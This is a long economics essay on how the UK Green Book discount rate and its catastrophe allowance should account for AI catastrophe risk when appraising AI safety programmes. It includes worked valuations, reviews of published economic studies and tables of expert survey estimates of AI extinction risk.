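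The result depends heavily on the size of the premium. If the right premium is 1 percent, as Freeman and Groom recommend for the average public project, n is at least 1 and the official can add the full 0.4 percent without removing anything. Replacing Stern's 0.1 percent with zero would change the correct rate by only 0.1 percentage points, while the two estimates of the premium differ by almost 0.8 points. Whether an official should add AI to the standard rate may therefore depend more on how closely the benefits of public projects follow national income than on the chance of catastrophe. HM Treasury gives no figure for the premium in L, so an official can't calculate n from the guidance.

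## Why a fixed allowance understates the value of reducing AI risk

A correct figure for L would be enough to appraise the reservoir, because a reservoir does not affect the chance of an AI catastrophe. But a programme of AI safety research is meant to lower that chance, and an appraisal leaves out the benefit of doing so if it uses the same discount rate whatever the programme achieves.

An appraisal measures a policy's benefit as the difference in value between a future with the policy and a future without it. Suppose an official accounts for catastrophe only through L. Society produces something worth £1 billion a year for as long as it survives, which is worth £28.6 billion today when discounted at 3.5 percent. A safety programme then permanently halves the AI hazard, from 0.4 to 0.2 percent a year. Society can now expect to last longer, but the official still discounts at 3.5 percent,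 gets £28.6 billion again and records a benefit of zero. The programme would therefore fail its appraisal however little it cost. The same method would also record no harm from a policy that doubled the hazard.

Freeman and Groom write that where policy affects the risk, "the hazard should be modelled directly". In this example, that means modelling a hazard that falls with the policy and stays at 0.4 percent without it. As before, pure time preference and the wealth effect add up to 2.5 percent.

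| How the appraisal treats AI risk | Rate without the policy | Rate with the policy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| L includes AI, and that part of L falls | 3.5% | 3.3% | £1.73bn |
| L includes AI, and the official adds AI again | 3.9% | 3.7% | £1.39bn |
| Nothing in L belongs in the rate, so AI replaces it | 2.9% | 2.7% | £2.55bn |
| L is fixed, and AI appears nowhere else | 3.5% | 3.5% | £0 |

If L already includes AI risk, adding AI separately counts it twice and makes the estimated gain 20 percent too low. The programme lowers the added hazard, but the AI risk within L stays at 0.4 percent and continues to reduce the value placed on the future that the programme protects. If L covers only other causes, nothing is counted twice and £1.39 billion is the right answer. In both cases, an official who adds an AI hazard to the standard rate and lets that hazard fall estimates the gain far more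 accurately than one who relies on L alone and misses the gain entirely.

If r is the discount rate without the policy and Δh is the cut in the hazard, the gain for a yearly benefit B is

gain = B × Δh / (r × (r − Δh))

The rate appears twice in the denominator, so an error in it distorts this valuation roughly twice as much as it distorts that of an ordinary project. If nothing in L belongs in the rate, the standard 3.5 percent undervalues the £1 billion a year by 17 percent. It undervalues the gain from halving the hazard by 32 percent, even when the official accounts for the fall in the hazard.

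The £1 billion only sets the scale of the table. If a catastrophe would destroy things worth £1 trillion a year, every gain is a thousand times larger, except the last, which is still zero.

### One-off and permanent cuts

Not every programme lowers the hazard for good. A government might pay for extra testing of one unusually dangerous AI system, which makes that system safer but does nothing about its successors. The value of a one-off cut is

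value = Δp × V

where Δp is the cut in the probability of catastrophe and V is the discounted value of the future that would otherwise be lost. If the danger lies some years ahead, the official also discounts the result back to today.

Suppose the testing lowers this year's chance of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points and leaves later years unchanged. At a discount rate of 3.5 percent, V is £28.6 billion, so the testing is worth about £57 million. If the cut is permanent, each year's reduction is worth slightly more, about £61 million, because the years that follow are also safer. Discounting £61 million a year at 3.5 percent gives the £1.73 billion in the table.

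Other hazards should reduce V. If a programme prevents an AI catastrophe and an asteroid ends society 40 years later, the programme has saved only 40 years. The hazard the programme removes should not reduce V, because it no longer threatens the future being valued.

This matters most if AI poses a single period of danger, after which the systems are either safe or have already caused a catastrophe. V should then include no AI hazard. With Stern's 0.1 percent a year for all other causes of extinction, the rate is 2.6 percent and V is £38.5 billion, so cutting the one-off risk by 1 percentage point is worth £385 million. At the standard rate it would be worth £286 million, or 26 percent less. V also depends on whether the background hazard persists for centuries or fades.

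### Whether more danger weakens the case for prevention

If a hazard raises the discount rate, a greater hazard seems to give people less reason to invest in the future. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that this applies even to investment in preventing extinction. In their view, people who come to believe that extinction is more likely will become more impatient and spend less on avoiding it.

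Their model separates the risk that one person dies from the risk that everyone does. Selfish people discount for both risks, since either would end their own consumption. If the population is constant, a family that cares equally about its descendants, or a government that cares about everyone, discounts only for the risk of extinction. This supports Freeman and Groom's case against using a death rate for L. Births can't make up for extinction, so that risk stays in the discount rate however much people care about their descendants.

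The paradox holds for a programme that removes a fixed amount of risk. If AI is the only catastrophe included in the discount rate, cutting its hazard by 0.2 percentage points is worth £2.55 billion when the hazard starts at 0.4 percent, but £1.73 billion when it starts at 1 percent, because the future being saved is then less likely to last.

But a more dangerous world also has more risk to remove. The gain from halving the hazard rises from £2.55 billion at a starting hazard of 0.4 percent to £4.76 billion at 1 percent. It keeps rising until the starting hazard reaches about 3.5 percent a year, or a 30 percent chance of catastrophe within a decade. The value of a programme that eliminates the hazard always rises with the starting hazard.

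Growiec and Prettner derive discount rates from the two risks, but their model does not include a decision about how much to spend on prevention. They allow one exception to the paradox, for an intervention that people believe will lower the risk. That exception covers nearly every programme an official would appraise as AI safety, because people propose such programmes only when they expect them to work.

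Their argument fits the Green Book better as a warning about fixed allowances. If the Treasury became more worried about AI and raised the catastrophe allowance, L, from 1 to 2 percent, every long-term benefit would have a lower present value, and a programme that reduced the danger would still get no credit for doing so.

### Why lives matter most

An AI catastrophe on the scale of extinction would destroy lives as well as income. L affects the value of lives more than the value of income because it makes up two thirds of the 1.5 percent health rate.

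A programme that saves the same number of years of life every year for 125 years is worth about 56 times one year's benefit at a constant discount rate of 1.5 percent. Without L, the rate is 0.5 percent and the programme is worth about 93 times one year's benefit. If the benefits continue for ever, the multiples are 67 and 200, so removing L triples the value. Removing L from the standard rate raises the value of a perpetual benefit by only 40 percent, because the wealth effect still accounts for most of the discounting.

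Some hazard belongs in the discount rate for lives, so removing L without replacing it overstates the benefit of reducing AI risk. Suppose society's survival provides years of life valued at £1 billion a year, and a programme halves the AI hazard as before. If L includes AI, the rate falls from 1.5 to 1.3 percent and the gain is £10.3 billion. Counting AI twice reduces the calculated gain to £6.2 billion, which is 40 percent too low, twice the error for ordinary benefits. If nothing in L belongs in the rate, the gain is £31.7 billion. Including Stern's 0.1 percent for other causes of extinction reduces it to £25 billion.

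Much of that value lies beyond the Green Book's horizon. Counting only the first 125 years reduces the gain from £31.7 billion to about £8.3 billion. The time limit can therefore understate the benefit to future lives by more than a mistaken L does, although leaving the fall in risk out of the appraisal understates it by more than either.

### Extinction is too large for marginal discounting

Even with the right hazard, the Green Book's discount rate can't put a value on extinction by itself. Freeman and Groom explain that discounting is an approximation for projects that change consumption slightly. If c is consumption per person in year t, x is the change that the project makes to it, U is wellbeing and β^t is the weight given to wellbeing in that year, the exact effect of the project is the sum over all years of

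β^t × [U(c + x) − U(c)]

An ordinary appraisal replaces the difference in brackets with x multiplied by the value of one extra pound at the expected level of consumption. This approximation works well for a small project such as a bypass. With the Treasury's μ of 1, it understates the harm of losing 1 percent of consumption by about 0.5 percent, but the harm of losing half of consumption by 28 percent.

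Setting x equal to the whole of consumption doesn't solve the problem. When μ is 1, the formula makes the loss infinite, because it describes people who are alive with nothing to consume, whereas extinction leaves no one alive. The discount rate doesn't include a value for being alive, so the appraiser has to judge that separately.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) sets the wellbeing of someone who is dead at zero and chooses the value of being alive to match the values that US agencies put on reducing the risk of death. A year of life for an average American is then worth about $250,000, roughly six times consumption per person of about $40,000. An official who counted only lost consumption would therefore miss about five sixths of the loss.

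### How published studies count the risk

In that paper, Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept for faster growth. He keeps the AI risk outside the discount rate. In his simplest model, using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and brings a 1 percent annual risk of extinction. The discount rate cancels out of the decision because the extra consumption and the possible extinction both affect every later year.

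The answer depends instead on how quickly extra consumption loses its value (μ). If μ is 1, it is best to use the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If μ is 2, it is best to stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, it is best not to use the AI at all, for either value of μ.

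His second model has a single risk at the moment society adopts the AI. Society should go ahead if

value without AI < (1 − risk) × value with AI

Jones applies the risk to the whole of the future with AI and uses a separate rate to discount wellbeing within each future. That rate is 2 percent: 1 percent for impatience net of births and 1 percent for mortality. Jones assumes growth of 2 percent a year without AI and 10 percent with it. The highest acceptable risk is then 35 percent when μ is very close to 1, 4.9 percent when μ is 2 and 1.9 percent when μ is 3.

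These results are a problem for the Green Book, which sets μ at 1. That value does little harm in a comparison of two rail schemes, but in Jones's model it would justify taking a one-in-three chance of extinction for faster growth. If the Treasury wanted to appraise AI risk in this way, it would have to defend its choice of μ much more carefully than it does now.

A fixed catastrophe allowance would also raise the limit on acceptable risk. Adding 1 percentage point to Jones's discount rate when μ is 2 raises the highest acceptable risk from 4.9 to about 5.5 percent, because society puts less value on the future it is putting at risk.

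Discounting less does not always favour caution, because it gives more weight both to what future generations would lose from extinction and to what they would gain from longer lives. If AI also halved the death rate, from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, the acceptable risk when μ is 2 would rise from 4.9 to 29 percent. Longer lives can directly offset a higher risk of extinction because both change the chance of being alive. In an extreme case Jones considers, where AI makes consumption infinite at once, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if death rates stay the same, but raises it from 30.4 to 91.2 percent if AI halves them.

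Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), is closer to the decision that a government department would face, because Jones assumes that AI is coming and asks how much to spend on making it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US GDP per person (about $85,000).

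The right amount to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, there is a one-off 1 percent risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. This calculation counts only people alive today. Giving some weight to a future population as large as today's would raise the best level of spending to 29.5 percent of GDP.

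Jones then repeats the calculation ten million times with different assumptions. The best level of spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP, and it is at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs. In the remaining third it is zero or very close to it, because the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. If the risk in his main case were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the best level would be zero. Jones chooses the ranges for how effective spending is rather than estimating them from evidence on safety research, so the 8.1 percent average is weak support for any particular budget.

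Jones's treatment of the hazard is sound, though. He models AI risk as a probability that spending can lower, and notes that other existential risks could enter through the discount factor, which he sets at 0.99 a year. Replacing that 1 percent of discounting with the Green Book's 1.5 percent for δ and L together would lower the value of avoiding the risk by only about 5 percent, because ten years is a short time to discount over and Jones takes the value of a life from government figures instead of building it up by discounting a long future. For a near-term danger to people alive today, L distorts the result little once the appraisal includes the fall in risk.

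*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), an earlier paper by Growiec and Prettner, reaches a larger figure by estimating instead what share of its consumption society should be willing to give up, every year for ever, to eliminate existential risk from AI. With a 3 percent discount rate and a μ of 1.5, the figure is at least 10 percent, even on the very low estimates of AI risk associated with the computer scientist Yann LeCun. That share is the most society should pay for a programme that removes the risk completely. Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal", but that doesn't follow from their figure without an estimate of how much risk real programmes would remove.

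*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) raises the more basic objection that work of this kind assumes a misaligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people, with goals that conflict with theirs) would harm people. Such a system might have reasons to help them instead, in which case the probability of catastrophe should be lower. This objection affects the size of the hazard but not the method, because the appraisal must still lower even a smaller hazard when a policy reduces it.

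Shulman and Thornley's calculation in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* is the closest to an official appraisal. They apply standard US methods to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, so their figures include disasters with survivors. They think a package of measures costing the US government less than $400 billion over a decade would lower the chance of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

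With a world population below 9 billion, a global catastrophe would give each American at least a five-in-nine chance of dying. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points therefore saves at least 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that all the costs come at the start of the decade and all the benefits at the end. Discounted at 7 percent, the highest rate that US guidance requires, the benefit is worth $646 billion today, still more than the cost. With their preferred assumptions of a 0.5-point cut in risk, $11.8 million a life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

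The weakest part of Shulman and Thornley's argument is their estimate of how much the package would reduce risk. They put the total risk at about 1.85 percent for the decade, so a cut of 0.1 percentage points would remove roughly a twentieth of it and a cut of 0.5 points more than a quarter. They support the lower figure by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and to judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

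The package is also mostly about pandemics. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, so the benefit-cost ratio is a poor guide to the value of the AI spending alone. On the cautious assumptions, that $10 billion would be justified if it lowered the decade's chance of catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

None of these studies is a UK impact assessment, and Jones uses US values for a life, as do Shulman and Thornley. The Green Book's health rate of 1.5 percent would make the US package look better. At that rate, the $1.27 trillion benefit is worth $1.09 trillion today, or $1.21 trillion without L, and both figures are well above the $400 billion cost.

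The value of a year of life could matter more. Shulman and Thornley also test the package at $100,000 for each year of life in good health and get a benefit of $412 billion, barely above the cost. At $50,000, the cautious version of the package would fail even with the Green Book's lower health rate, because its benefits would be about $349 billion. Removing L would raise them to only $385 billion. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence uses a standard range of £25,000 to £35,000 to decide which treatments the health service should fund, up from £20,000 to £30,000 before April 2026. At values that low, the package would pass only if it reduced the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points.

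## How the size and timing of AI risk compare with a constant 1 percent

The worked examples so far assumed an AI hazard of 0.4 percent a year. Published estimates, converted to the same unit, run from about 0.005 percent to 7 percent. Some of that range reflects disagreement about AI, and the rest arises because the questions differ. Some questions cover only extinction, while others include any disaster that costs $100 billion. A few have no end date, so an official has to assume one to calculate a yearly hazard.

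### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The estimates closest to the Green Book's 1 percent come from individual researchers and cover the next ten years. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction over the same period above 10 percent. A 10 percent chance over ten years is a hazard of 1.05 percent a year, which is close to L only by coincidence. Hinton added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

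The largest recent survey of AI researchers set no time limit on its question about catastrophe. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences in 2023, and analysed 1,580 responses. It asked for the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent.

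The median implies a hazard of 0.14 percent a year if those researchers had the period to 2100 in mind, or 0.53 percent if they meant the next 20 years. An official who trusts every respondent equally should use the mean instead, because a project's expected benefit depends on the average survival probability. The mean implies 0.27 percent a year to 2100, nearly twice the hazard from the median. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives quartiles of 1 and 25 percent for what appears to be the same survey, which imply about 0.01 and 0.38 percent a year to 2100.

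AI Impacts got responses from only about a tenth of the people it invited. Researchers at the companies building the most advanced systems are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the journals and conferences it drew its sample from.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* comes closer to what an appraiser needs, because it gives probabilities for three dates. In May and June 2026 the institute asked its panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within a five-year period. It asked them to assume either slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, or rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert gave 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by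 2100 with slow progress, and 1, 5 and 10 percent with rapid progress.

The average hazard between two dates comes from the fall in the survival probability. With rapid progress, survival falls from 0.95 in 2050 to 0.90 in 2100, so the hazard over those 50 years is

ln(0.95 / 0.90) / 50 = 0.11 percent a year

| Implied hazard, percent a year | To 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
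| Slow progress | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Rapid progress | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

In both scenarios the hazard roughly halves after 2050. This decline is a rough guide to what any one expert believes, since the median answers for different dates may come from different people. The same experts gave a 15 percent chance, or 0.22 percent a year, of a catastrophe this large from any cause by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. That annual rate is less than a quarter of L, even though the definition includes disasters that 90 percent of people might survive.

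The hazard is much higher for milder events. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, which is about 4 percent a year. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts consulted in late 2025 judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if current practice continued. That is a hazard of more than 2.1 percent a year for each risk, but a loss of $100 billion counted as catastrophic, and one very destructive hurricane can cost that much. An official shouldn't multiply a reservoir's benefits by the chance of avoiding such an event, because nearly everyone would still need water after it.

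Two smaller surveys show how far researchers disagree. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and more than four in ten gave at least a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe this century. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors put the chance at 60 to 80 percent, or roughly 4 to 7 percent a year. Others thought the evidence very weak, and some thought too little is known to give a number.

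### Earlier estimates

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a one-in-ten chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction, a permanent collapse or an inescapable dystopia.

The 2023 AI Impacts survey asked the same general question as the latest one. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. According to IFLScience, a version limited to the next 100 years also gave 5 percent, so leaving out an end date may not have changed the typical answer much. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, whose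 median answer was 10 percent. The models probably repeat what people have written, including published surveys, so they add little independent evidence.

The lowest estimates come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) to debate their forecasts. Karger and colleagues defined extinction as a human population below 5,000. The median forecast for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3 percent among about 30 AI experts and 0.38 percent among nearly 90 superforecasters.

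| Who gave the estimate | Event caused by AI | Period | Probability | Hazard, percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2026 | Death of all humans | 10 years | 10% | 1.05 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, rapid progress, 2026 | Death of over 10% of people | To 2100 | 10% | 0.14 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None given; 2100 assumed | 10% | 0.14 |
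| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None given; 2100 assumed | 5% | 0.07 |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 10% | 0.11 |
| Tournament's AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | 3% | 0.04 |
| Tournament's superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | 0.38% | 0.005 |

Hinton gave the same probability as Ord but over a tenth of the time, so his hazard is ten times higher. Over a century, the typical answers from groups of researchers and forecasters are all far below 1 percent a year. None of these figures comes from a record of past AI catastrophes, and the wording of a question can greatly affect the answers. Karger and colleagues found that the public's median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5 percent to one in 15 million when they reworded the question.

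### Ten dangerous years or a permanent 1 percent

Hinton's 10 percent risk over a decade is almost identical to a constant hazard of 1 percent a year for the first ten years. If the danger then ends, the survival probability stays at 90 percent, whereas a constant 1 percent hazard lowers it to 37 percent after 100 years.

Suppose again that a project pays £1 billion a year for as long as society survives, and that pure time preference and the wealth effect total 2.5 percent. Call that rate d. If the hazard is h for T years and zero afterwards, a yearly benefit B has a present value of

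B × [(1 − exp(−(d + h)T)) / (d + h) + exp(−(d + h)T) / d]

The first term is the value of the benefits during the dangerous period, and the second is the value of all later benefits. With h at 1.05 percent and T at ten years, the terms are £8.42 billion and £28.04 billion, a total of about £36.5 billion. At a constant 1 percent, the benefits in the first ten years are worth almost the same, £8.44 billion, but the later benefits are worth only £20.13 billion.

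An official who accepted Hinton's estimate and used the Green Book's 3.5 percent rate to represent it would therefore undervalue this permanent project by 22 percent, because ten years of danger reduce its value only as much as a constant hazard of 0.24 percent a year would. For a project that lasts only ten years, the 3.5 percent rate would be almost exactly right.

| When the AI risk falls | Survival to year 30 | Survival to year 100 | Present value |
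|---|---|---|---|
| No AI risk | 100% | 100% | £40.0bn |
| 10% in years 0–10, none later | 90% | 90% | £36.5bn |
| 10% spread over 74 years, none later | 96% | 90% | £38.1bn |
| 10% in years 40–50, none at other times | 100% | 90% | £38.7bn |
| 1% a year for ever | 74% | 37% | £28.6bn |

A 10 percent risk of catastrophe reduces the project's value by £3.5 billion if the risk comes in the next ten years, but by only £1.3 billion if it comes 40 years later, because by then the project has already delivered the benefits with the highest present value.

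Timing also affects how quickly a safety programme has to work. If the danger lasts ten years and a programme takes five years to have any effect, about half the risk has passed before the programme can reduce it. The same delay matters far less if the hazard is 1 percent a year for a century, because 95 of the 100 dangerous years remain. Assuming a constant rate can therefore understate the harm from delay, even if the average over the century is correct.

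### What the Green Book's long-term rates imply

If L falls to about 0.86 percent after year 30 and 0.71 percent after year 75, as the health rates imply, the chance of catastrophe by year 125 comes from adding up the yearly hazards:

30 × 1.00 + 45 × 0.857 + 50 × 0.714 = 104.3 percent

The survival probability is exp(−1.043), or 35 percent, so the chance of catastrophe is 65 percent. The Treasury doesn't publish this figure. It is an inference from the health rates that treats all of L as a hazard, whereas the Treasury lowers the rates only because the parameters are uncertain.

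HM Treasury's published discount rates for its test without pure time preference fall to 1.71 percent after year 125, 1.29 percent after year 200 and 0.86 percent after year 300. If the catastrophe allowance, L, remains a third of each rate, it falls to 0.57, 0.43 and 0.29 percent. The implied chance of catastrophe by year 300 is then 85 percent.

The implied chance of catastrophe by 2100 is about 49 percent, more than three times the 15 percent that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave for all causes if AI progress is rapid.

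Uncertainty about the hazard is still a good reason for L to fall. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 2 percent a year for ever or zero. The average is 1 percent, but the chance of surviving 100 years is 57 percent, compared with 37 percent if the hazard were known to be 1 percent a year. The longer society lasts, the more likely it is that the hazard was zero. The equivalent yearly hazard falls from 1 percent today to 0.54 percent in year 50 and 0.24 percent in year 100, much faster than the Green Book's implied L.

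### Whether the danger passes

In an appendix to *The Precipice*, Ord rejects pure time preference and argues that the wealth effect doesn't apply to humanity's survival, because that effect concerns how much extra money is worth to richer people. He would discount only for the chance that a catastrophe prevents future people from existing. He objects to a constant rate for this, partly because the long-run hazard is uncertain and partly because he thinks the present danger is unusual.

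Ord puts the total existential risk over the next century at one in six, mostly from technologies that people have recently developed or may develop soon. He estimates natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about one in 10,000 per century. He argues that if humanity learns to manage its technologies, the total risk could fall to a low level and stay there.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that much of the case for reducing existential risk depends on that fall. He starts from a simple model in which each century that humanity survives is worth v and each brings the same risk, r. Humanity's expected future is worth

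v × (1 − r) / r

At Ord's one in six, that is five centuries. Now suppose a programme cuts the risk in this century alone by a fraction f. The chance of survival rises by f × r, and surviving this century is worth v / r, counting the century itself and everything expected to follow. Multiplying the two gives

gain = f × r × v / r = f × v

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how large the risk is. Cutting it by a tenth is worth a tenth of the value of a century, whether the risk is one in six or one in a hundred. Even removing it completely would be worth no more than the value of one century.

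The same programme is worth more if the danger passes. Suppose the risk is one in six this century and one in 10,000 in every later one. If humanity survived this century, it could then expect to last about 10,000 more, and the programme would be worth about 167 centuries instead of a tenth of one. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the gain falls to about 32 centuries, and if it lasts 50, the gain falls to about 0.12 centuries. The gain is very large only if the risk falls both soon and by a large amount.

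Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner gave one reason to expect a fall in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), where he suggested that richer societies will spend more on safety because extra consumption matters less to them than staying alive. Thorstad answers that the danger in Aschenbrenner's model comes from how much people consume, whereas the danger from AI or engineered pathogens comes from what the technologies can do. A society could build a dangerous system without consuming more than it does now.

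Someone can share Thorstad's doubts and still place a high value on reducing the risk. If there is a 10 percent chance that the risk falls to one in 10,000 after this century, the expected gain is nearly 17 centuries. That chance would have to be about one in 1,700 for this possibility to add as little as the tenth of a century in Thorstad's basic model. His argument therefore depends on strong confidence that the danger will persist, unless one rejects expected values that come mostly from small probabilities.

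Ord's limit of one century also applies only to programmes that reduce risk in this century. If a programme permanently lowered the risk by a tenth, from one in six to 15 percent per century, the expected future would rise from five centuries to 5.67. That gain is more than six times as large as the gain from cutting only this century's risk by a tenth, though still small compared with what Ord hopes for. Better methods for controlling AI systems could have this kind of effect if later developers kept using them.

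A more specific reason to expect the danger from AI to fall is that the period in which people first build systems more capable than themselves may be the most dangerous. If they learn to control those systems, they could use them to reduce other risks. But one safe system doesn't guarantee that its successors will be safe, and somebody may build a dangerous one centuries later. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures fit a partial fall better than no fall or a fall to almost zero, since the implied hazard after 2050 is about half its earlier level.

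This dispute matters much less in a standard Green Book appraisal, because the standard rates end at year 125. If an official counts years of life up to that date and discounts only for the hazard, a constant hazard of 1 percent a year gives the equivalent of 71 years of benefits. No hazard gives all 125, which is only 75 percent more. Ord and Thorstad disagree by a factor of more than a thousand because they also count the centuries after year 125.

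## Why disasters that leave survivors change the sign of the adjustment

Adding a hazard to the discount rate makes sense if the catastrophe leaves nobody to benefit. But the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts about a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of people, which could leave billions alive. The survivors would still need water, power and medicine. If they were much poorer, an extra pound would be worth more to them than to people in an ordinary year, so the risk of a survivable disaster would be a reason to lower the discount rate.

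The earlier project pays £1 billion a year for ever. With pure time preference and the wealth effect together at 2.5 percent, it is worth £40 billion without AI risk. At a hazard of 0.4 percent a year, about £5.5 billion of that value lies in the years after a catastrophe. Extinction eliminates that £5.5 billion. If the catastrophe instead halves everyone's consumption permanently and leaves the project running, each later pound is worth twice as much (with μ at 1), so the £5.5 billion counts double.

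| Effect of the catastrophe | Present value | Equivalent discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe risk | £40.0bn | 2.5% |
| Extinction | £34.5bn | 2.9% |
| Consumption halves, project unharmed | £45.5bn | 2.2% |
| Consumption and the project's benefits both halve | £40.0bn | 2.5% |
| Consumption halves, project destroyed | £34.5bn | 2.9% |

The hazard is the same in the last four rows, but the correct adjustment ranges from +0.4 to −0.3 percentage points. If the catastrophe were equally likely to be extinction or a halving of consumption that left the project intact, the two effects would cancel and the official could leave AI out of the rate.

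The number of deaths also affects whether a disaster raises or lowers the discount rate. Suppose a disaster kills 10 percent of people and halves the consumption of the rest. There are then nine tenths as many people, and an extra pound matters twice as much to each. A benefit of £1 to each survivor therefore has 1.8 times the total value it would have in an ordinary year, which lowers the discount rate. If 60 percent die and the survivors' consumption still halves, the multiple is 0.8 and the disaster raises the rate, as extinction does. The Green Book's method would not capture this because it uses consumption per person.

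### The case for saving against a bad future

Someone who might lose their job has a reason to save more, because a pound would matter far more to them if they were unemployed. Economists call this precautionary saving. A society that might become much poorer has the same reason to invest, even in projects with a low return, and a lower discount rate allows more of those projects to pass appraisal.

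Freeman and Groom work through an example using the Treasury's values for δ, μ and growth. They calculate the risk-free rate, which is the discount rate for a benefit that is certain to arrive. With only ordinary variation in growth, the rate over ten years is 2.46 percent. Adding a 2 percent chance that consumption will be 50 percent lower at the end of the decade reduces the rate to 2.26 percent. If the 2 percent chance were of extinction instead, the rate would rise from 2.46 to 2.66 percent.

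The example enters the 50 percent as a continuously compounded rate, so consumption ends about 39 percent below today's level. Consumption is then half of what it would have been after a decade of normal growth, so an extra pound is worth about twice as much as it would have been.

Most of the fall in the rate comes from lower average growth. The chance of disaster reduces average growth from 2 to 1.86 percent a year, which takes 0.14 percentage points off the wealth effect. Greater uncertainty about growth takes off another 0.05 points, and the fact that the surprise can only be bad takes off 0.01. These last two reductions are the precautionary part, and they become more important when μ is higher or the disaster is deeper.

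The discount rate also depends on how long the damage lasts. In one of Freeman and Groom's simulated economies, consumption has a 2 percent chance each year of falling by 40 percent and never makes up the loss. Discount rates there are much lower than in an economy without disasters. Rates are higher if there is an even chance that consumption mostly recovers the next year, as it did after Covid, but they fall again if a second collapse can follow the first. An AI system that disabled the payment network for a month would therefore hardly affect the rate for a benefit in year 30, whereas one that permanently destroyed much of the economy would lower it.

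Past growth is a poor guide to these risks. If a country has avoided disaster by luck, its average past growth will overstate its prospects. Financial economists call this a peso problem. No AI disaster appears in any record of past growth, so a discount rate based on that record leaves the risk out.

### Projects that fail in a disaster and projects that pay off

The risk-free rate applies to benefits that do not depend on how the economy does. Freeman and Groom next consider two risky projects, each with an expected benefit of £100 million in year ten if there is no disaster. One has high fixed costs and loses £200 million in the disaster. The other protects people and delivers £500 million in the disaster.

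| Percent a year, μ = 1 | No disaster risk | Project loses £200m in the disaster | Project delivers £500m in the disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-free rate | 2.46 | 2.26 | 2.26 |
| Systematic risk premium | 0.10 | 0.75 | −0.61 |
| Discount rate | 2.56 | 3.01 | 1.65 |

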